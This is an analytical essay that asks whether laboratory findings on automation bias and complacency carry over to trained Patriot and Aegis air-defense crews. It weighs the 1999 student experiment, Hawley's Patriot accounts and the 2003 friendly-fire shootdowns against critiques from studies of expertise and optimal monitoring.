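# Do Laboratory Findings on Automation Bias Apply to Air-Defense Crews?

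## What the experiments measure and what air-defense crews do

People show automation bias when they use an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves, and so adopt the aid's errors. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits, and later studies covered healthcare, law and public administration. Defense analysts also use automation bias to explain friendly-fire shootdowns, such as the two by US Army Patriot missile crews in 2003. The experimental evidence comes largely from short sessions at desktop simulators, often with students. Patriot crews do a different job under different conditions, so whether the findings apply to them depends on the details of both the experiments and the job.

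### Automation bias and its neighbors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on an aid's wrong advice when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the engine instruments look normal. The person may never look at the other evidence, may look at it and discount it, or may look at it without taking it in. An error of omission is failing to notice or act on something because the aid gave no prompt.

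Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the cost of failure warrant. Complacency often leads to automation bias, but each can occur without the other. An operator who never checks a display is complacent, but makes no error if the display happens to be right all day. Automation bias occurs without complacency when an operator checks the computer, sees evidence that contradicts it, and follows it anyway.

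Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting an aid's advice when following it would have given the better result. An air-defense crew that distrusts its computer may let a real missile through. Any aid that is sometimes wrong can lead to both failings. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* starts from this problem. In the study, 24 people judged whether aircraft would pass too close to one another, with help from an aid that was right 90 percent of the time. Participants would be wrong once in ten decisions if they always followed the aid, but would lose any help it offered if they always ignored it.

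Published definitions of automation bias tend to describe it as relying too much on an automated aid. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it this way, as does *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies. The usual standard for judging how much is too much is calibrated reliance, which means following an aid about as often as its actual accuracy in the situation justifies. Researchers still disagree about why people depart from this standard. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a "cognitive heuristic" account, in which people follow the aid as a mental shortcut, from an "overtrust" account, in which they believe the aid more than it deserves.

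### The student experiment of 1999

In the standard experiment, people do a monitoring task with an automated aid that is usually right but fails on a few planned occasions, while correct information stays on display. This design began with *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, which the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka describes the procedure and results in *Automation*, the final report to NASA on the same research.

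Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit, each alone in a cubicle with a personal computer, a joystick and a box of buttons. NASA software divided the screen into four quadrants. In the first, the student used the joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle, a continuous task that took most of the student's attention. The second showed the student's aircraft moving slowly across a map, and the student had to press a button at each red or blue waypoint it passed. The third held four gauges. When a needle occasionally moved into a red zone, the student had about ten seconds to press the right button before the gauge reset itself. In the fourth quadrant, the aid announced events and recommended responses for half the students, while the other half received no prompts there.

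After two five-minute practice runs, everyone completed eight trials of 8 minutes 20 seconds. The trials took a little over an hour in total and included 100 events, about one every 40 seconds. The aid handled 88 events correctly. On six it failed to report the event, and on another six it recommended an action that the gauges or map contradicted. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that all the other instruments were always accurate. In principle, a student who checked every message could have avoided every error.

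Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it rules out the possibility that people overlook 41 percent of such events even without an aid. The scoring was lenient for both groups, since any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing.

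The aided students also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, or 65 percent. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 percent followed all six. The 65 percent rate has no comparison group, and could not have one, because unaided students received no recommendations to follow. It applies to one task and one aid, and there is no measure of how often unaided students would have pressed the wrong button on those occasions anyway.

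Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the three percentages to aviation professionals as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. The article omitted that the aided students did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. The aided group gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the other 12. A student who obeyed the aid blindly would have scored 88. The aided group's average was barely higher, although its members had perfect instruments in front of them.

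Overtrust alone does not easily explain the students' answers to the questionnaire that followed. The aid announced 94 percent of events, and by Skitka's count 94 percent of its directives were correct. The students estimated both figures at around 82 percent, so they underrated the aid, yet they still followed its bad advice. Those who said that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation was stronger for errors of commission (0.66) than for errors of omission (0.44). Correlations among 39 people cannot establish causes, but these would make sense if the students had handed a chore to the aid without thinking especially highly of it.

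### How a Patriot crew engages a target

Patriot is a ground-based system that defends against aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. A firing battery has a radar and eight launchers, which the crew runs from a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes the usual crew as a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications operator. The officer typically decides whether to fire, with the assistant's support.

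The crew works under a battalion command post that coordinates several batteries. A tactical director and an assistant sit at the post's two consoles. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a field-manual chapter, the battalion and brigade directors discuss identification on one voice circuit while their assistants handle engagements on another. At a further level, an Air Force controlling authority grants permission to engage, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years.

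An engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the computer opens a track, a record of the object's position, motion and assigned identity. Classification then determines the type of object, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Identification determines whose it is and labels the track unknown, friendly or hostile. The evidence includes the object's location and speed, its electronic emissions and its response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that electronically queries an aircraft's transponder. A correct reply suggests that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may have failed.

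Once a track is labeled hostile, the battery may engage it. The computer sends a launch command to a selected launcher, the radar picks up the missile, and the computer steers the missile toward the target until its seeker can take over. A person can still abort the missile in flight.

How much of this a person does depends on two settings, one for identification and one for engagement. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the computer finds and ranks threats, but the system fires only if a person authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at any target that meets its criteria unless a person stops it. The operator's job then becomes supervisory control, which means monitoring the process as the machine runs it and stepping in when needed. Hawley complains that automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points where an operator can influence the computer's reasoning short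 of halting it.

The history of the automatic mode explains some of this. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where traffic is more ambiguous, and when the Army fielded it in 1984 the guidance was not to use automatic mode. But intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and too complicated for a person to direct step by step, so crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, official Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

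### How an Aegis ship does it

Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot, combines radar, computers and missiles aboard warships. Kahn and colleagues find that the two systems' functions closely match. On Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew switches on in advance.

| What the computer does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays the track | Manual identification | Manual identification | Weigh the evidence and assign an identity |
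| Assigns an identity | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | Monitor the labels |
| Picks out threats | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Order the shot |
| Picks out threats and fires | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Stop the shot if it is wrong |

The larger difference is how many people handle a track. A warship's crew follows the surrounding traffic and controls the weapons from the combat information center, a room of displays. In the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, which describes these centers in general and not Aegis specifically, an air tracker and an identification operator work under a tracking supervisor, who keeps the contact data accurate and reports to a weapons coordinator. A tactical action officer oversees the whole team. In *The Detect-to-Engage Sequence*, a U.S. Navy training scenario set on a guided-missile cruiser,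 this officer responds to an approaching attack aircraft. The officer tells the team the intended action, chooses a weapon, reports the signs of hostile intent to the commander responsible for air defense across the group of ships, and authorizes release once the weapon system has locked on.

Aegis crews keep much of this work even when the computer could do it. Kahn and colleagues write that several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track and can do so by hand while the system is in an autonomous mode. They quote a 1991 Navy manual that warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not answer. If time is short, according to the manual, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy.

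The student task most resembles semi-automatic mode. In both, the computer advises and a person presses the button, so a wrong shot requires an act and "error of commission" describes it well. In automatic mode, a wrong shot happens if nobody intervenes in time. The operator still adopts the computer's error, but by doing nothing. The 1999 experiment did not test this because its aid never acted by itself. The evidence available for checking the computer also differs. The students knew that their gauges were infallible. A tactical control officer who doubts a hostile label can consult other indications, but any of these may also be wrong, so following the computer against one of them is not necessarily a mistake.

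### Three meanings of "carries over"

External validity is the degree to which a result found in one study holds for other people, tasks, outcomes and settings. Applying laboratory findings on automation bias to air defense means generalizing from undergraduates to air defenders, from watching gauges to sorting radar tracks, from a wrong button press to a destroyed aircraft, and from a laboratory to a shelter or ship in a war zone. Discussions of external validity often consider only the people. The psychologist Egon Brunswik objected to this decades ago. According to an essay from the Brunswik Society (2022), he accused psychologists of a "double standard" because they sample participants carefully but generalize freely to conditions they never sampled.

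*External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which drew on experiments about aggression, argued that whether a laboratory result generalizes depends on what participants take the situation to mean rather than on how lifelike it looks. It also insisted that generalization is an empirical question, which nobody can answer just by inspecting the laboratory. Engineers make a related distinction when they describe fidelity, which is how closely a simulated task matches the real one. A simulator has physical fidelity if it reproduces the equipment, and psychological fidelity if it reproduces the judgments and pressures of the real task.

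The claim that the 1999 findings carry over to Patriot crews could mean three things. It could mean only that the effect can occur there, so that some trained operator will at some time accept a wrong identification despite contrary evidence. One well-documented case would prove this. It could also mean that the effect has the same direction, so that crews with an aid miss more unannounced events than crews without one. Proving this requires a comparison, and the claim has to specify which outcome is compared, because the aided students missed more unannounced events but scored better overall. Finally, it could mean that the effect is the same size, so that crews miss about 41 percent of unannounced events with an aid and about 3 percent without one.

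The size of the effect is much the hardest of these to defend. The students' error rates come from a task with an event every 40 seconds, a ten-second window for the gauges and an aid that failed on 12 events in 100, and there is no reason to expect the same rates once those features change. Multiplying 65 percent by the number of false tracks that a Patriot battery encounters would not give a valid forecast. Training and design can do without the size, because knowing that an error can occur is reason enough to train crews against it, and a designer who knows the direction of an effect can tell which way a change is likely to move error rates. But the size is needed to estimate how many aircraft a new mode would endanger and compare that with how many missiles it would stop.

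In a 1983 paper, *In Defense of External Invalidity*, Douglas Mook argued that experimenters often want to test a prediction about what ought to happen in the laboratory, not to generalize to the world outside. Mook observed that critics routinely fault experiments for unrepresentative participants and artificial settings because they assume the experimenter meant to generalize. An artificial finding can still be interesting because it shows "what can occur, even if it rarely does". Mook added that when a researcher does generalize, artificiality may even strengthen the finding.

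The 1999 study fits this defense well. It tested whether missed events result from general inattention or from the presence of an aid, and comparing identical events with and without the aid is a good way to find out, even though the cubicle was unlike a cockpit. The students went wrong despite having flawless instruments and a plain warning, but this strengthens the finding less than it seems to, because they also had little experience and little to lose, and both might have made them worse than professionals. Mook's argument defends the experiment, but not every use that people make of it. Showing that automation bias can occur does not show that it occurred in a particular shootdown or that it is common among crews.

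Before going from saying that automation bias can occur in air-defense crews to claiming a direction or size, we need to know whether five main differences between the experiments and Patriot operations matter. Most of the experiments used students, and one at West Point used cadets, whereas trained soldiers operate a Patriot console. The participants monitored gauges that were either in the red or not, while crews have to interpret ambiguous tracks. Students took part for course credit, but a crew's mistake can kill an aircrew or the people the battery defends. The students' aid failed every five or six minutes during a session of about an hour; crews may use theirs for months and seldom see it fail. Finally, each student worked alone, while a Patriot officer has an assistant at the next console and is in contact with a battalion.

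## The case that laboratory findings predict crew errors

People who expect the laboratory findings to hold in air defense argue that a Patriot shelter and a laboratory, despite their differences, both contain a person with limited attention and a machine that is usually right, and that this is enough to produce the errors. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Hawley, who had watched Patriot develop from the inside, wrote that the 2003 shootdowns were "incidents waiting to happen" from the day crews first switched to automatic mode.

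### The attentional model

Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people monitoring automated processes and, separately, automation bias in people using decision aids. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the same shift of attention underlies both.

In their model, an aid's record of reliability and consistency combines with the person's general attitude to technology to create what they call complacency potential, a readiness to check less. Whether the person does check less depends on the circumstances, above all on how much else there is to do. A busy operator shifts attention from the raw data behind the aid's output to the tasks that seem to need it. The raw data were the gauges and the map for the students of 1999, and would be a track's speed, height and electronic replies for an air defender.

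Skipping a check usually does no harm, because the aid is usually right. The operator has saved effort without any visible harm, so they become more willing to check less and more likely to skip the next check. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this loop to "learned carelessness". It weakens when the aid fails and the operator notices. But if the aid fails while the operator's attention is elsewhere, the result is an error of omission or commission. In this account, the operator doesn't need to be lazy or foolish, because each skipped check is reasonable given the ones before it.

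Some of the support comes from an experiment that Parasuraman published with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993. Non-pilots simultaneously steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated engine monitor. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, people whose only task was engine monitoring did it well. The competing work therefore seems essential, which limits where the model applies. A Patriot crew sorting dozens of tracks during a raid has plenty of competing work, but a crew watching an empty sky at night does not. If that crew's attention slips, the more likely cause is the strain of watching for something that rarely happens, which psychologists study separately as vigilance.

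Another experiment from 1993 came closer to air defense. Leonard Adelman and colleagues gave operators in a simulated air-defense task an expert system that could take over some of the tracks. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command and Control Systems* (Hawley, 1994) reports that the operators let the system handle more tracks and spent the time they gained on high-priority cases. However, they handled less critical but still important cases worse than they did without the system. The attentional model describes this trade-off, and whether it is a good one depends on what the neglected tracks turn out to be.

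### Why experts should be affected too

If the cause is limited attention, expertise offers only partial protection. An expert knows better which data matter, but still has to leave some unwatched when there are too many. An expert has also spent more hours with the aid, and if most of those hours were uneventful, the loop has run for longer. Under the model, there is therefore reason to expect that experience makes people more vulnerable in one respect, even as it makes them more skillful in others.

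Parasuraman and Manzey also drew on studies of professionals, including one in which experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that detected conflicts between flight paths. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were worse at finding it than when they worked without the aid, and their eye movements suggested that they had been looking at the radar less.

Training reduced automation bias in two laboratory studies but did not eliminate it, and even a partial reduction would matter to an organization deciding how to train its crews. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, students who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer errors of commission than other students, but no fewer errors of omission. In 2008, Manzey, Elin Bahner and Anke-Dorothea Hüper had 24 people run a simulated process-control plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants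 who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though still not thoroughly enough.

A plausible reason for the difference between the two kinds of error in the 2000 study is that bad advice gives a forewarned person something to be suspicious of, whereas silence does not. If so, warnings about automation bias should help a Patriot crew more in semi-automatic mode, where the computer must prompt the crew for a decision, than in automatic mode. Neither study tested this, or the effect of anything like months of military instruction.

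### Hawley's 1992 paper

Hawley's account appears to offer a forecast about Patriot itself, which the experiments cannot. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army was very pleased with the system's automatic mode. Hawley was then working on an automation project at Fort Bliss, Texas, home of the Army's air defense school, and had concluded from research on people and automation that the Army was heading for trouble. Conversations with the people who developed the system and its training "got nowhere", so Hawley wrote a paper, "The Human Side of Automation: Lessons for Air Defense Command and Control", which summarized the research and applied it to air defense. The project ended late in 1992, and the Army did not change course.

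In 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley later gave his paper, then 12 years old, to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days afterward, one of the inquiry's lead technical specialists asked whether Hawley had really written it in 1992 and said it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (Operation Iraqi Freedom).

A warning written in 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns, would be stronger evidence than explanations written afterward, but it is hard to establish what the warning said. Hawley describes the 1992 version as unpublished and instead cites a 2005 report with the same title, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). That report cannot show what the 1992 version said, because its authors prepared it in 2004 as part of the Army's response to the shootdowns. It discusses the misclassified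 tracks and the findings of the boards of inquiry, and it cites research up to 2004.

The 2005 report lists eight problems to expect when designers automate without enough regard for people:

- The system brings fewer benefits than promised.
- Operators have more to monitor.
- Belief that the system is always right leads them to skip checks.
- They become monitors instead of active controllers.
- They lose touch with what the system is doing, and eventually lose their skills.
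- Their errors move to a higher level, where the consequences can be worse.
- Crew members interact less and coordinate badly when they need to.
- Training requirements go up.

The third item comes closest to the usual account of 2003. It cannot have appeared in the 1992 paper in its present form, because its source is a 1996 paper by Mosier and Skitka. Hawley may have made the same point earlier from other sources. Several of the other items rest on work from the 1980s and could easily have been in the 1992 paper.

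The closest public record of Hawley's thinking at the time is the 1994 report, which covers related work from October 1992 to September 1993. In it Hawley warned that operators of automated systems may lose track of the situation, and so notice an abnormal event late and take too long to decide what to do. He also warned that they may lose their skills through lack of practice. The first warning fits a crew that fails to halt a wrong automatic engagement. But the report contains no warning about friendly fire, excessive trust in the computer or misclassified tracks. Its main purpose was to propose a simulator, so the 1992 paper may well have gone further.

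### Could the forecast have failed?

A forecast is good evidence only if events could plausibly have proved it wrong. Hawley claims that human-factors specialists are very good at predicting what kinds of errors will happen, but concedes that they are very weak at predicting when and how many. Judging them on the kinds of errors is fair, but a list like the one from 2005 does not easily meet that standard, because Hawley and colleagues include both excessive trust and its opposite, noting that operators may lose trust in equipment that fails often. The list would fit a crew that shot down a friendly aircraft as well as one that ignored a correct warning and let a missile through. Because it gives no date, even a decade of safe operation would not have refuted it. If the 1992 paper had predicted that crews in automatic mode would fail to stop attacks on misidentified friendly aircraft more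 often than crews in semi-automatic mode would order such attacks, events could have proved it wrong.

It is also unclear how much credit for the forecast belongs to the psychology. Hawley knew Patriot well. Development studies before 1984 had already suggested that its engagement rules were too "brittle" for unusual or ambiguous situations, and there were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991. Someone with no knowledge of psychology could have predicted from this that Patriot would one day mislabel a friendly aircraft. The psychology adds the prediction that the crew would fail to catch the mistake. But the research that Hawley summarized in 1992 was broader than the experiments on automation bias and predated them. A successful forecast would therefore support the general idea that people supervise automation badly more than it would support the findings of 1999.

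The testimony comes entirely from Hawley, who gave it in 2017 and did not name the specialist. The specialist read the paper after investigating the shootdowns, and so knew what to look for. Anyone in that position will be struck more by where the paper matches the events than by where it doesn't. Hawley makes the same criticism of an Army board that concluded afterward that an officer had had enough evidence to stop the second engagement.

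*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) examines how MANPRINT, the Army's program for fitting systems to the people who use them, worked on Patriot for two decades and missed the problems behind the shootdowns. The report was an obvious place to bring up the 1992 paper. Hawley found no discussion of effective human supervision or inadequate training in the available assessments and test reports, but did not mention having raised such concerns in 1992. This omission matters little, because the review covered official documents and would not have included a working paper.

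None of this is reason to doubt that Hawley warned the Army. The warning agrees with the position Hawley describes holding since Patriot's development, and trouble did come. But it supports only the most modest claim, that air-defense crews can make such errors. Hawley had planned to collect better evidence. The 1994 report proposed a simulator for experiments on air-defense automation, using a simplified game that participants could learn in two or three days. Hawley expected the results to "still generalize to the real-world performance situation". The contract ended for lack of money before the experiments began.

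### Training or attention?

Hawley and Parasuraman both support this case but differ slightly on the cause. In his 2007 report, Hawley uses the term automation bias for what happened to Patriot crews and traces it to other people's decisions. According to Hawley, designers left operators with whatever the computer could not handle. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but either nobody told the users or the users took little effective action. The Army trained crews in rote drills, encouraged them to trust the system without question and put inexperienced people in key positions. On this account, a crew with better training and franker information should do much better.

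If attention is the main cause, well-trained crews should still make these errors at a noticeable rate, whereas if the main cause is poor preparation, the errors should become rare as preparation improves. Hawley's explanation, poor preparation, is harder to test because any accident can be blamed on inadequate training afterward. By 2017, Hawley had moved toward the more pessimistic view. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, and he thought reliable supervision of a complex one was in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

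### Weapons decisions against the clock

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, applied the same research to weapons in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). Cummings argued that time pressure can make automation bias worse. High levels of automation suit rigid tasks in which failure is unlikely, but military command involves changing constraints and imperfect decision aids. Cummings therefore advised against high automation there and recommended keeping people active in the decision.

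This gives the argument a needed reason why a weapons crew might do worse than a student with a gauge. An experiment by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman, which used a simulated command-and-control task, provides a second reason. According to Hawley and colleagues' summary, more reliable automation did more harm when it failed. Both reasons still depend on extending results from simulations to combat.

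Time pressure also makes automation bias harder to identify. If checking a track takes 20 seconds and the crew has 10, following the computer may be the best decision available, even when the computer is wrong. An error under those conditions would be evidence that the crew had been put in a bad position, but only weak evidence of bias. To attribute the error to automation bias, an investigator has to know that the crew had time to check and either didn't check or disregarded what it found.

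Cummings's remedy also has limits. Hawley accepts that defending against a mass ballistic missile attack requires high automation. A person who authorizes every shot also may not be deciding anything. In 1994 Hawley compared the keyboard entries and switch actions in Patriot's semi-automatic mode to the logbook entries that some designers require to keep operators alert. People can make such entries without thinking about what they mean.

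### What the view has to find

If the laboratory findings predict crew errors, trained operators using an aid should make more errors when it fails than equally trained operators working without one, and long experience with a reliable aid should not eliminate this difference. If experienced air defenders checked their tracks about as often as the computer's error rate warrants, that would seriously weaken the claim that the errors come from how human attention works in general.

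The effect should also occur with real consoles and ambiguous tracks. The model predicts that people monitor an aid worst when it has performed consistently and they are busy with other things, and better when its reliability visibly varies. A crew that has seen Patriot misclassify tracks in training should therefore catch more of its mistakes than a crew that has only seen it succeed.

If air-defense crews are prone to automation bias, investigations of real shootdowns should contain evidence of it. The record has to show that the crew had contrary evidence within reach and time to use it, but either did not look or gave it too little weight. It is not enough that the system mislabeled an aircraft and the crew shot it down, because a crew with no other information would also have fired. If the rules of engagement required the crew to fire on what the screen showed, the error may lie with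 whoever wrote the rules.

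## The case that they mislead about trained crews

Critics of applying the laboratory findings to trained crews make two objections. Some accept that people defer too readily to computers, but think this tendency varies so much with knowledge and training that results from novices are a poor guide to professionals. Others think it is a mistake to look for a bias in the operator at all, because a crew that seldom checks a reliable computer may be using its time well or following orders. A critic eventually has to choose between these objections, because the first assumes operators have a bias that training can change, and the second rejects that assumption.

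### What people know and how often they follow advice

A large experiment supports the idea that knowledge changes the effect, and its task was much closer to air defense than watching gauges. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on a set of defined features. They first completed five practice rounds with clear images, no time limit and feedback on their answers. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with ten or seven seconds to answer and images that hid some or all of the airplane's features.

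In most rounds, the participant then received a second opinion and could switch answers. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described it as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still going through them, and its advice was either right or wrong. Besides these eight combinations, there was a ninth condition in which participants got no advice and their first answer stood. Horowitz and Kahn assigned the conditions at random and counted how often people switched. Participants who received advice switched 23 percent of the time. This average includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they switched more often than that when it disagreed.

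Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining familiarity with AI, experience of coding and of AI applications, and two quiz questions that only 25 of 9,016 people both got fully right. People at the bottom of the scale had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer on an algorithm's advice. The chance peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent at the top. In the raw averages, the rate leveled off after falling from its peak. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have. On their reading, people who know nothing about AI are reluctant to rely on it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

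If they are right, experiments on novices could badly overstate the problem among people who know their system well. Some of their other results also suggest this. They compared switches that corrected a mistake with switches that abandoned a right answer. Among people who had done badly in practice, corrections made up about half of these switches at the lowest levels of AI background and nearly 70 percent at the highest. People who got every practice round wrong switched on an algorithm's advice more than 25 percent of the time, whether or not it had finished its training. People with perfect practice scores switched about 20 percent of the time for a fully tested algorithm and 16 percent for one still in training. Trained air defenders ought to resemble the people with perfect scores.

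Soldiers also have their own reasons to learn when to doubt a computer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that officer cadets study military technology and can expect to use it in combat, where lives depend on it. The West Point cadets they tested relied on advice more appropriately than similar civilians did, although they also give reasons to expect the opposite, including the pressure to decide quickly and officers' awareness of their own limits.

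The switching rate in the 9,000-person experiment doesn't by itself measure bias. If a 20 percent rate at the bottom of the scale counts as aversion, 16 percent at the top should count as more of it. How often people should have switched depends on how good the advice was, and it was worthless. Half of the eight kinds of advice were wrong, and they were assigned at random, so the adviser did about as well as a coin toss. Participants had little way of knowing this, because the survey's descriptions of the adviser gave no accuracy rate. A low switching rate could therefore reflect either good judgment or stubbornness. The growing share of corrections is better evidence of judgment, although it would also grow if people higher on the scale had made more mistakes to begin with.

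Horowitz and Kahn could not assign people a background in AI, and people who write code differ from those who do not in ways that a survey cannot fully adjust for. Most participants were also close to guessing, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when chance alone would give 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing loses very little by taking another's answer, whereas a trained operator may be giving up a sound judgment.

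Horowitz and Kahn chose members of the public partly because they saw no reason to think that the people who identify aircraft in real national security work would do the task differently. Anyone who cites their curve to argue that trained crews are different has to reject that assumption. The curve also concerns knowledge of AI in general, and a Patriot operator could know a great deal about machine learning without knowing which tracks Patriot tends to mislabel.

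The strongest claim against this objection is Parasuraman and Manzey's statement that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice". The objection still holds, because simple practice with a reliable aid mostly teaches people that the aid works, while other training can show a crew how and when its computer fails. Kahn and colleagues take a middle position in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. They write that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors, but that organizations can reduce it through training, design and processes.

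### When not checking is the right choice

An operator who spends time confirming one label has less time for the other tracks, so infrequent checking may not be a bias at all. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, argued in 2000 that someone who rarely checks a very reliable system may be dividing their attention as well as anyone could, even though they will miss some failures. To show that the person was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have checked and then show that they checked less.

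Checking the computer is worthwhile only when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm that a check would prevent, exceeds the harm that checking would cause. Suppose that a Patriot computer mislabels one track in 1,000, and that looking away from the other tracks for ten seconds on a quiet day causes one point of harm. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much the value of a check depends on circumstances.

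| Situation | Chance of a wrong label | Loss prevented | Expected gain | Cost of checking | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant track that nobody plans to engage | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | No |
| Track the crew is about to fire on, quiet day | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | Yes |
| Track the crew is about to fire on, missile attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | No |
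| As above, but of a kind the computer often mislabels | 1 in 20 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | Yes |

Checking costs 5,000 points during the attack because the delay might let a real missile through, and a 1-in-200 chance of losing something worth 1,000,000 comes to 5,000. At these values, a check starts to pay once the computer mislabels more than one such track in 200. If the other evidence is so ambiguous that checking exposes only half of the wrong labels, the break-even point rises to one in 100. (How sure a crew should be before it fires is a separate question.)

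The argument therefore applies to only part of air defense. It justifies ignoring most of the tracks on the screen most of the time. But a wrongful shootdown is so serious that a crew about to fire can hardly ever justify skipping a useful, available check if it has time for one. The argument is strongest when missiles are arriving and the crew has very little time to act.

A crew also has to know the failure rate for the kind of track in front of it, because an overall average could hide a much higher rate for certain tracks. According to Hawley, Patriot crews may never have heard about the tracks that the system misclassified in tests. A crew that believed the failure rate was one in 1,000 when it was one in 20 would reason correctly from the wrong number and skip a check it should have made. Moray and Inagaki had this kind of possibility in mind when they wrote that "so-called complacent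 behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency*, an article on the term by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

The same reasoning applies to the 1999 experiment. If a gauge stays in the red for ten seconds and the best use of an operator's time is to glance at it every 30 seconds, an operator who does so will miss about two events in three. The students missed 41 percent of events, but that figure cannot show that they looked at the gauges less often than they should have.

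In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to establish how often people should check an automated task. They modeled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among them. When they applied the model to existing data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, which is consistent with complacency. But these people became more efficient over time. Under the attentional model, they should have become less efficient, because each harmless skipped check encourages the next.

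Their result also suggests that higher reliability does not always justify fewer checks. In their task, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. The simple rule in the table treats each check as a separate decision, whereas a person scanning several instruments has to find a schedule that works for all of them.

There is also evidence that people use aids far from optimally. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, compares people's decisions with a statistical ideal. In its experiments, an aid improved people's performance but left it "highly inefficient", whether the aid expressed its judgment as a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio or words. With aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time, people came closest to the ideal with the least accurate one, but an aid that is right 60 percent of the time has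 little to offer, so people lose little by using it badly. These results count against assuming that operators reliably find the best way to use an aid by themselves. They do not establish overreliance, since a person can also use a good aid inefficiently by ignoring it.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

If an investigator concludes that a crew accepted a wrong label because it was complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that the crew accepted the label, the conclusion names the error without explaining it. *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) makes this criticism of the concept of complacency in general. It argues that complacency substitutes one broad term for another instead of breaking a large idea into things that people can measure, that no observation could prove it wrong, and that people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant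 to cover. It calls for researchers to spend less effort inferring states of mind and more describing what people do.

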